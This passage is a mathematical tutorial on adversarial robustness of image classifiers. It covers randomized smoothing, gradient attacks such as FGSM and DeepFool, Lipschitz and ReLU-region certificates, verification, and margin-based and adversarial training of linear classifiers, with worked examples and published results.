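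Three papers from 2020 show that changing the noise can't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Their proof uses a linear classifier with equal weights, which adds up the coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by ε changes the sum by dε, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, so a shift of the order of σ/√d is enough to overturn the vote. A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold for this classifier too, so it can't guarantee a larger radius.

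Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They prove that if noise can certify a fixed L-infinity radius for all base classifiers, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99 percent of the pixels. Since pixel values have a limited range, the noise eventually obscures the image. They conclude that dividing the L2 radius by √d is almost optimal. Yang and colleagues find a similar limit even for noise that varies with the input.

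How much this matters depends on how much noise the images can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise. If we double an image's width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so we can roughly double σ. The L2 radius and √d then both double, so the L-infinity radius stays about the same instead of shrinking.

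Another way around the limit is to collect more information than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention a method that does this but takes 100 times as long. Double sampling measures the votes under a second noise distribution as well. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), it can certify L2 radii that grow in proportion to √d, which would cancel the division by √d.

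### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The main practical obstacle is now the computation the votes require. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran a network 2,000 times per ImageNet image, with σ = 0.5, and certified correct labels for 56 percent of images at an L2 radius of 0.14. So few votes are enough because a radius this small requires a p_A of only 61 percent.

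Their own method replaces the certificate with a test calibrated on a sample of unlabelled images, which reduces the total to 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. The test accepts the label for 56 percent of images, counting both correct and incorrect labels, compared with 70 percent for ordinary smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker. The test has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a label that an attack has changed, but this is an average over many inputs and gives no lower bound on the distance for any particular input.

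*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces computation by treating the network as linear near each input and calculating much of the noise's effect instead of sampling it. The paper reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Other work tries to raise p_A by removing the noise before classification. Diffusion-denoised smoothing denoises each noisy copy with an image-generating diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoised images differ slightly from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the classifier robust to this difference, which improves the L2 results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that taking a vote over five denoised versions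 of an image, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on clean images.

Smoothing also has a growing competitor in networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. Their certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since trained networks of the competing kind with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, and report that the networks' certified accuracy keeps improving with size.

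## Estimating and bounding the distance for neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and most then apply a simple nonlinear function to the results. These functions bend the decision boundary, so no single weight vector gives the distance to it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) cites a proof that, for one common type of network, deciding whether the label stays the same throughout a norm ball is NP-complete. No known method can therefore settle every case quickly as networks grow. In practice, researchers bound the distance instead. An attack that changes the label gives an upper bound, and a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change it gives a lower bound. Both the attacks and the proofs rely on the distance formula for linear classifiers with several classes.

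### Several linear classes

Suppose the running example has three classes, with w₁ = (3, 4) and b₁ = 0, w₂ = (0, 0) and b₂ = 0, and w₃ = (−2, 4) and b₃ = 1. The scores of x = (2, 1) are 10, 0 and 1, so x gets label 1. As before, for each other class, we divide the gap between its score and the score of class 1 by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

| Rival | Gap in score | Difference in weights | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
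|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 10 | (3, 4) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Class 3 | 9 | (5, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest value in each column. It is 1.8 in L1 and L2, where class 3 is nearest, and 1.43 in L-infinity, where class 2 is nearest. The shortest L2 perturbation moves the input to (0.2, 1), where classes 1 and 3 both score 4.6.

The smallest pairwise distance is the distance to the decision boundary because of the shape of the region with label 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this region as a convex polyhedron whose faces lie on the pairwise boundaries. Leaving the region means crossing a face, so no shorter perturbation can change the label. The closest point on the nearest pairwise boundary is also on the edge of the region, since every other pairwise boundary is at least as far away. The closest point on a more distant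 pairwise boundary may lie where a third class already has the highest score.

### Replacing the weights with a gradient

Over a short enough distance, a smooth score is almost linear. Its gradient lists how fast the score changes with each input number, and it takes the place of w. For two classes, this gives the estimate

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖′

where f is the score and ‖·‖′ is the dual norm. With several classes, we use the gap between two scores and the difference between their gradients.

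The estimate can be too small or too large. For example, the curved score f(x) = x₁x₂ is 2 at x = (2, 1). The score is zero on the two axes, and the nearer one is at distance 1 in all three norms. The gradient at x is (1, 2), so the estimates are 2/2 = 1 in L1, 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 in L2 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 in L-infinity. The L2 and L-infinity estimates are too small because the gradient also includes the effect of moving towards the farther axis.

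Many attacks use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by approximately ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. In their experiments, this approximation explained most of the damage from small perturbations.

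The loss gradient is a poor guide to distance, even for a linear classifier. A common loss for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score multiplied by the true label. In the original two-class example, s is 10, and an L-infinity perturbation of size 1 lowers it to 3. A linear approximation of the loss predicts a rise of 0.0003, but the actual rise is 0.049, about 150 times as much. Because the score is linear here, all of the error comes from the curvature of the loss. Linearising the score is therefore a better way to estimate distance.

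### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, not too nonlinear as many researchers had first suspected. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε can change a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmd for d inputs with an average absolute weight of m. For a given m, this change grows with d while the size of the perturbation stays at ε, so many individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

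They argued that the same happens in neural networks because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. An attacker can then treat the loss as linear and take one step:

r = ε · sign(∇loss)

The fast gradient sign method adapts the L-infinity attack on a linear classifier to neural networks by using the loss gradient in place of the weights. The method is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a neural network.

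The attack was effective against the networks of 2014. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST digits, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9 percent. A maxout network, which has several layers, misclassified 89.4 percent of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation. It shows that the gradient often points in a damaging direction, but a step that changes the label can still be much longer than necessary.

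The attack still caused an error rate of 55.4 percent on a network built from radial basis functions, which respond strongly only near particular points, but the network had low confidence in its mistakes. Deep networks can in principle do better than linear classifiers because they can keep their output constant around each training input and still give different inputs different labels, but ordinary training doesn't require them to do so.

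The linear explanation originally predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the slower √d growth described earlier for a single linear unit also applies to most standard architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, the √d growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training but faded when they penalised large gradients more strongly. They also found that the last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients, so a network can become easier to attack as it becomes more accurate.

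### DeepFool

The fast gradient sign method needs a budget in advance. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by applying the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the scores and their gradients at the current point.
2. Treat every score as linear and find the nearest pairwise boundary.
3. Move to the closest point on that boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.

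For two classes and the L2 norm, each step is −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂². If the classifier is linear, the first step reaches the boundary and its length is the exact distance. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, slightly lengthened if necessary to cross the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapt the method to other norms. They use the dual norm of the gradient difference to determine which boundary is nearest, and they replace the perpendicular step with the shortest step to the linear classifier's boundary in the chosen norm.

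For the curved score x₁x₂, DeepFool's first L2 step goes from x = (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.2), the second to about (1.575, 0.003), and the third almost exactly to the axis. The total perturbation is (−0.42, −1), with length 1.09, although moving straight down by 1 would have been enough. The first step moves sideways because the gradient at x has a horizontal component, and no later step undoes this.

| Norm | Estimate from the gradient at x | DeepFool | True distance |
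|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

If a perturbation changes the label, the distance to the decision boundary is at most the size of that perturbation. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound, because a shorter perturbation in an untested direction might also change the label. The estimate from the gradient at x is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

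DeepFool can also overshoot. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(6 − 3x₁ − 4x₂), and the score f = h₁ − h₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. At x = (2, 1), h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 10 and its gradient is (3, 4), as in the running example. Once 3x₁ + 4x₂ drops below 6, h₂ becomes positive and the score falls twice as fast. The score reaches zero when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is 3, at an L2 distance of 7/5 = 1.4 from x. DeepFool's first step has length 2, so it crosses the boundary and the method stops there. Searching back along the line towards x would shorten the perturbation to 1.4.

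In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the slower search that Szegedy and colleagues used. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Slower search | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
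| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

On MNIST, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for the slower search. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair because that method limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm, while the table reports its L2 norm. The experiment also used a single perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of them, so images near the boundary received much larger perturbations than necessary.

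### When gradients mislead an attack

An attack can fail even when the boundary is close, because the gradient may contain no useful information. If we multiply w in the running example by 20, the score rises to 200 and the distance stays the same. The gradient of the loss is now proportional to e^(−200), which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged and the classifier appears immune. DeepFool still finds the correct distance of 2, because it uses the gradient of the score.

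A score that levels off also causes trouble for DeepFool. Applying tanh to the original score squeezes it between −1 and 1 without changing any label. At x the new score is almost exactly 1 and its gradient is tiny, so DeepFool's first step is about 24 million long. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives a similar explanation for vanishing gradients in networks, which is that their outputs can become nearly constant far from the boundary.

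Some defences have relied on hiding gradients in this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work from 2018 that broke the leading defences of this kind by replacing the missing gradients with approximations. The distances to the nearest errors had always been small, but the earlier attacks had failed to find those errors.

### Lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

To guarantee a distance, we need to know the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere an attacker might go. A score has Lipschitz constant L if

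|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. A perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/L can't bring the score to zero, so |f(x)|/L is a certified radius.

For a linear score, the smallest valid L is the dual norm of w, and the radius is the exact distance. For other differentiable scores, L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs. In the two-unit network, the steepest gradient is (6, 8), with an L2 length of 10, so the certified L2 radius is 10/10 = 1. The true distance is 1.4, which is larger because the score at first falls at only half the maximum rate, while the bound is calculated using the maximum rate all the way from x.

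With several classes, one option is a single constant L for the whole list of scores, with input and output changes both measured in the Lp norm. Brau and colleagues then give the certified radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The factor 2^(1/q) comes from Hölder's inequality. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score list with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and 2^(1/q) is that vector's dual norm. The factor is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L-infinity.

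This bound can be loose even for a linear classifier. In the three-class example, L is 8 in L1, 5.73 in L2 and 7 in L-infinity.

| Norm | Radius from one constant | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| L2 | 1.11 | 1.8 |
| L-infinity | 0.64 | 1.43 |

Using a separate constant for each pair of classes avoids this loss. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a check that requires the gap to each rival class to exceed that pair's constant times ε. For a linear classifier, the pair's constant is the dual norm of the difference in weights, so the check is exact.

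For a deep network, L is hard to find. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers. For L2, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. The product is a valid bound, but it can be much too large because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 · 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million.

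In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the bounds computed for standard pretrained networks vacuous. The resulting radii are correct but too small to be useful. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound reduces the problem by considering only gradients near the input, but these are also hard to bound in a large network.

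The alternative is to build a network whose constant is known in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve L2 distances between inputs, so the score gap can stay large. Training still has to produce a large gap, since a network with constant 1 and nearly equal scores has a certified radius close to zero.

In the two-class case, the certificate is exact if the score equals the signed distance to the boundary. The score's gradient then has length 1 near the boundary. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to output this distance "signed distance classifiers".

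### Exact distances inside one region of a ReLU network

ReLU networks offer another way to get a guarantee because they are piecewise linear. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its weighted sum forward, or off, outputting zero. The inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Within each polytope, the network is a linear classifier with weights and constants specific to that region.

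Croce and Hein compute two distances from x, both with the dual norm. The first, d_B, is the distance to the nearest hyperplane where a hidden unit would switch. The second, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary that the network would have if the weights at x applied everywhere. For a correctly classified input, there are two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, the true distance is d_D.
- If d_B < d_D, the true distance is at least d_B.

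In the first case, the network is linear throughout the ball of radius d_D around x, so the linear formula applies. In the second, a unit may switch before the attacker reaches the predicted boundary, and the weights at x don't determine the network's output after that. Limits on the inputs can also make the true distance larger.

In the two-unit network, the second unit switches on when 3x₁ + 4x₂ falls to 6. From x = (2, 1), the L2 distance to this switch is d_B = 4/5 = 0.8. The predicted decision boundary is farther away, at d_D = 2, so the guarantee is only 0.8. At the input (0, 1), both units are on, the score is 2 and the local weights are (6, 8). Here d_D = 0.2 is smaller than d_B = 0.4, so the true distance is exactly 0.2.

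The next table compares the bounds for x = (2, 1).

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the region, d_B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Lower bound from the Lipschitz constant | 1.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| True distance | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Upper bound from DeepFool | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |

Combining the two lower bounds gives a better one. Within an L2 distance of 0.8, the score falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, so it is still at least 6. Beyond that, it falls by at most 10 per unit, so the attacker must move at least another 0.6 to reach the boundary. The combined lower bound is 1.4, which equals the true distance.

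Large networks have many hidden units, so at least one is likely to switch near any given input. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to push both the switching hyperplanes and the decision boundaries away from the training inputs, in L1 and L-infinity distance at once. Their convex-hull theorem extends the guarantee to the norms in between.

A complete verifier can close the remaining gap between the bounds. For a given ε, this program either proves that no perturbation of size at most ε changes the label or finds one that does. Testing the midpoint between the bounds halves the interval each time, so ten tests starting from L2 bounds of 1 and 2 locate the distance to within 0.001. Each test can be very slow, because the problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest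 that compares the speed and scalability of verifiers on the same hardware.

### How flat the boundary is near the data

Gradient-based estimates work best where the boundary is nearly flat. Franceschi and colleagues define this using the plane tangent to the boundary at the point closest to x. Within some radius of x, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to the tangent plane, one slightly nearer to x and one slightly farther away. For example, if the boundary is at an L2 distance of 2 from x and the tolerance is 10 percent, the two planes are at distances 1.8 and 2.2 from x. Under this condition, their results on random noise apply to neural networks, with the gradient at the closest boundary point in place of w.

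Evidence suggests that the decision boundaries of real networks are nearly flat locally. Franceschi and colleagues show two-dimensional slices in which the decision boundaries of image classifiers are almost straight. Their noise estimate, which assumes local flatness, also matched the measurements on VGG-19 described earlier.

Both kinds of evidence concern random directions, but an attacker can choose the direction. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input numbers. If the boundary curved sharply in 100 perpendicular directions and were flat in all the others, a random direction would have, on average, less than 0.1 percent of its squared length in the curved directions. The boundary would look straight in random slices, but an attack could still exploit its curvature. The evidence therefore supports predictions about noise more strongly than estimates of the smallest perturbation.

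The error of the estimate also depends on how far the input is from the boundary. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) search for the boundary along a straight line in the direction of the gradient at x. They prove that, if the boundary is smooth enough, this method's error has a known limit for inputs within a certain band around the boundary. For example, the boundary of the score x₁x₂ consists of the two axes. From (2, 1), the line reaches the boundary at (1.5, 0), which gives a distance of 1.12, while the true distance is 1. From (2, 0.1), the estimate is only 0.1 percent too long.

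The width of the band depends on how quickly the gradient changes, which is hard to determine for a trained network. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues estimate the width experimentally and use it to derive lower bounds on the distance. They test these bounds with strong attacks, none of which finds a perturbation smaller than the bound. The bounds could still be wrong if the estimated width is wrong.

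### Attacks and certificates in 2026

DeepFool typically takes about three steps, whereas current minimum-distance attacks take hundreds. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these current attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image. One of them starts with a first-order estimate of the distance, using the dual norm of the gradient. It then shrinks its search radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

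They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, on 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that they had not used to choose the combinations. They scored each method by how closely it approached the smallest distances that any attack in the pool had found. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity. The smallest distances found are still only upper bounds, because every attack in the pool could miss the same closer perturbation.

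Hu and colleagues report the following certified accuracies for LipNeXt, their network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose L2 distance to the decision boundary is provably at least the stated radius.

| Images | L2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
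| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network had 512 million parameters and trained partly on synthetic images. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the one for the larger radius is much less accurate on unperturbed images. At a radius of 0.14, their certified accuracy on ImageNet is below the 56 percent that Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained with randomized smoothing, but LipNeXt needs one run per image instead of 2,000. An L2 radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.42/√3072, or about 1.9/255, which is a quarter of the L-infinity radius commonly used for CIFAR-10.

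Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to certify this way. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the output can change arbitrarily fast when inputs are unrestricted. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring parts of an image without attention or convolutions. It shifts some of the values sideways, which preserves their L2 length.

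A Lipschitz bound can also help to detect attacks. If an attacker changes an image's label with a perturbation of size at most ε, the altered image must be within ε of the boundary, so the Lipschitz bound limits its score gap. Zhang and colleagues reject every input whose gap is below that limit. With a valid global Lipschitz constant, this catches every successful attack of size at most ε. Ordinary networks have no useful global constant, so the researchers use a local estimate instead and can formally certify only some of the detections. The method can also reject many clean images. For an ordinary VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.5 in the L2 norm, one of their detectors rejected 93.6 percent of unperturbed images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2 percent.

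Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when its proof is mathematically correct, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and networks run on numbers with limited precision. Murray searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier and found them on three ordinary networks, at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use in practice.

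The risk is greater if the attacker controls the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in practice they magnify rounding errors. The network's accuracy was still 98.33 percent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that received a different label. The same manipulation produced false certificates for 7.9 percent of certified images on CIFAR-10. Murray's own certifier calculates how large the rounding errors can be anywhere in the norm ball and requires the score gap to cover them as well. It rejected every certificate the search had shown to be false and takes only milliseconds per image.

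## Training a linear classifier for a large margin in a chosen norm

So far, we have measured distances for classifiers with fixed weights. We can also choose the weights during training to keep the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs, using the same norm that bounds the expected attacks.

If some linear classifier labels every training input correctly, the data are separable. Making the smallest distance as large as possible is then the same problem as making the dual norm of the weights as small as possible:

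minimise ‖w‖′ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ

The label yᵢ is +1 or −1, so the condition requires every score to have the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

### Why small weights give a large margin

As before, let s be the score multiplied by the true label. If a classifier gets every training input right, the smallest distance from a training input to the boundary is the smallest s divided by ‖w‖′. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no distance, so we can scale them until the smallest s is 1. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖′, which is largest when ‖w‖′ is smallest.

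Requiring the smallest s to be at least 1 gives the same answer as requiring it to be exactly 1. If every s were at least some c greater than 1, we could divide w and b by c and still meet the condition with a smaller norm. So the smallest s is always 1 when the norm is minimized.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) takes this equivalence from a textbook on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal and colleagues and calls the solution a maximally robust classifier. The minimisation finds the largest ε that the training data allow, so nobody has to choose a budget in advance.

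For L2 attacks, the problem is the standard support vector machine, which maximises the geometric margin. For L-infinity attacks, we minimise the sum of the absolute weights. This favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero, and there is always a solution with no more nonzero weights than training inputs. For L1 attacks, we minimise the largest absolute weight. Shrinking any other weight doesn't reduce this maximum, so solutions tend to have many weights of the same size. The L1 and L-infinity problems can each be solved with a single linear program. Mangasarian needed 2d linear programs because his data were not separable.

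Two of the earlier inputs, (2, 1) with label +1 and (1, −2) with label −1, illustrate all three cases. The last three columns give the smaller of the two inputs' distances.

| Classifier | w | b | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| running example | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| trained for L1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| trained for L2 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
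| trained for L-infinity | (0, 0.67) | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two inputs differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 3 in the second. The L-infinity classifier ignores the first coordinate, the L1 classifier weights both equally, and the L2 classifier weights them in the ratio 1 to 3. Each classifier has the largest possible distance in its own norm, but less than the largest possible in the other two.

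### A limit set by the class means

However we train, the data limit how far a linear classifier can keep its inputs from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues prove this for the L2 norm, and the argument works for any norm. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have means μ₊ and μ₋. When we average s over the data, b cancels, and the average of s/‖w‖′ is

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖′) ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

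The inequality is the generalized Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the linear classifier makes no errors, the left side is the average distance to its decision boundary, so this average cannot exceed half the distance between the class means.

Classification errors raise the limit, because Fawzi and colleagues count the distance of a misclassified input as positive. If b is 0 and no input has an L2 norm above M, the L2 limit rises by 2M times the error rate, which is a small correction for an accurate classifier.

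The table has one input per class, so the inputs are the class means. Half the distance between them is 2 in L1, 1.58 in L2 and 1.5 in L-infinity, so each of the three trained classifiers reaches the limit in the norm it was trained for.

The limit also explains the toy task with vertical and horizontal lines. If all line positions are equally common, the lines contribute equally to both class means, so the means differ only in overall brightness, by 2a per pixel. The limit is therefore a in L-infinity and a√d in L2. With a = 0.01 and 28 × 28 pixels, the L2 limit is 0.28, although a full line of brightness 1 has an L2 length of 5.3. No choice of weights can exceed this limit, but it does not apply to a nonlinear classifier that detects the direction of the line.

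### Adversarial training of logistic regression

Real data are often not separable, so most training methods minimise an average loss instead. Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with the loss ln(1 + e^(−s)). Adversarial training replaces each training input with the most damaging version within the budget ε. The loss rises as s falls, and the worst perturbation lowers s by ε‖w‖′, so for a linear classifier we can write the worst-case loss exactly:

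ln(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖′)))

In the running example, the input (1, −2) with label −1 has s = 5. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.5 lowers s by 0.5·7 = 3.5, to 1.5, which raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.20.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the L-infinity version, but their printed formula also multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which reverses the penalty's effect for inputs with label −1. In the example, the formula would raise s to 8.5, as if the attack made the input easier to classify. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out the mistake and give the correct loss in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

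Multiplying w and b by a positive number k also multiplies s − ε‖w‖′ by k. If every training input is on the correct side and farther than ε from the boundary, this quantity is positive for every input, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like. If any input is closer than ε, its loss grows without limit as k increases, so the best weights are finite.

When ε is too large, the best weights in adversarial training are all zero. Suppose the classes are equally common and ε exceeds half the distance between their means in the norm of the attack. By the inequality above, the average of s − ε‖w‖′ is then negative for every nonzero w. Because the loss is convex, the average loss for any such w exceeds ln 2, the loss when w and b are both zero.

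If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the class means differ by at most 1 in any pixel. An L-infinity budget of ε = 0.5 is therefore too large unless some pixel is always white in one class and always black in the other. Galloway and colleagues found that training a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s failed at this budget. They attribute the failure to overlapping class means.

### How weight decay differs

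Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖ to the average loss. When the penalty uses the dual norm ‖w‖′, weight decay closely resembles adversarial training, which also discourages a large ‖w‖′ but puts the penalty inside the loss function.

An increase in the inside penalty raises the loss substantially only for inputs that an attack can bring near or across the boundary. The loss rises by about 0.05 per unit of additional penalty when s − ε‖w‖′ is 3, and by about 0.95 when it is −3. The outside penalty adds the same amount to the loss however safe the inputs are.

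Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in adversarial training because its penalty can fade once the classifier is confident. They called L1 weight decay more pessimistic. It becomes even more pessimistic with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could change it independently, while a single perturbation usually can't align with all the weight vectors at once. In their maxout networks trained on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left training error above 5 percent, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

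Galloway and colleagues object that the penalty fades only when predictions are confident and correct, which a large ε makes impossible. When most inputs are within reach of the attack, the loss is almost linear and adversarial training behaves like weight decay with coefficient ε. By the scaling argument, which side is right depends on whether the data are separable with a margin greater than ε. If they are, the penalty can fade completely, and otherwise part of it remains.

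For the L2 norm, if d is the signed distance of an input from the boundary, then s = ‖w‖₂·y·d, and its worst-case value is ‖w‖₂(y·d − ε). Adversarial training shifts every distance by ε towards the wrong side. Weight decay leaves the distances unchanged but reduces ‖w‖₂, which changes how much weight the loss gives to near inputs relative to far ones. Weight decay can therefore affect robustness, even though rescaling the weights of a finished classifier doesn't move its boundary.

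### Weight decay and the tilt of the boundary

When ‖w‖₂ is small, the loss is nearly a straight line, ln 2 − s/2, over the whole data set, so minimising it means maximising the average of s. With equally common classes, the best direction for a weight vector of a given small length is μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the class means. This direction also reaches the L2 limit on the average signed distance. However, the classifier is less accurate, because a nearly linear loss gives little extra weight to inputs on the wrong side of the boundary.

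Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe how the boundary can tilt when a classifier is trained without weight decay. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second varies only between −0.05 and 0.05 in both. With weights (1, 0), the input (1, 0) is at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights (1, 10) also label every input correctly, since the second coordinate changes the score by at most 0.5, but the same input is now only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the boundary. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so the problem doesn't show up on ordinary test inputs.

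Training can tilt the boundary this way if the second coordinate helps with a few difficult inputs. Because the coordinate varies so little, it needs a large weight to have any effect, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

Galloway and colleagues tested these ideas on the 3s and 7s. The table gives error rates on test images before and after an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.25. The first row is Goodfellow and colleagues' original result.

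| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| difference between the mean images as weights | 5.2% | about 60% |
| the same, then tuned with L2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| L2 weight decay from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

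Using the average 3 minus the average 7 as the weight vector reduces errors under attack by more than a third, so much of the original classifier's weakness came from tilt. L1 weight decay does better than L2 weight decay here, as expected for an L-infinity attack, because L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity. Adversarial training has the lowest error under attack in the table, but Galloway and colleagues prefer L2 weight decay because of how the classifiers respond to a different attack, described below.

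### When robust training and regularisation coincide

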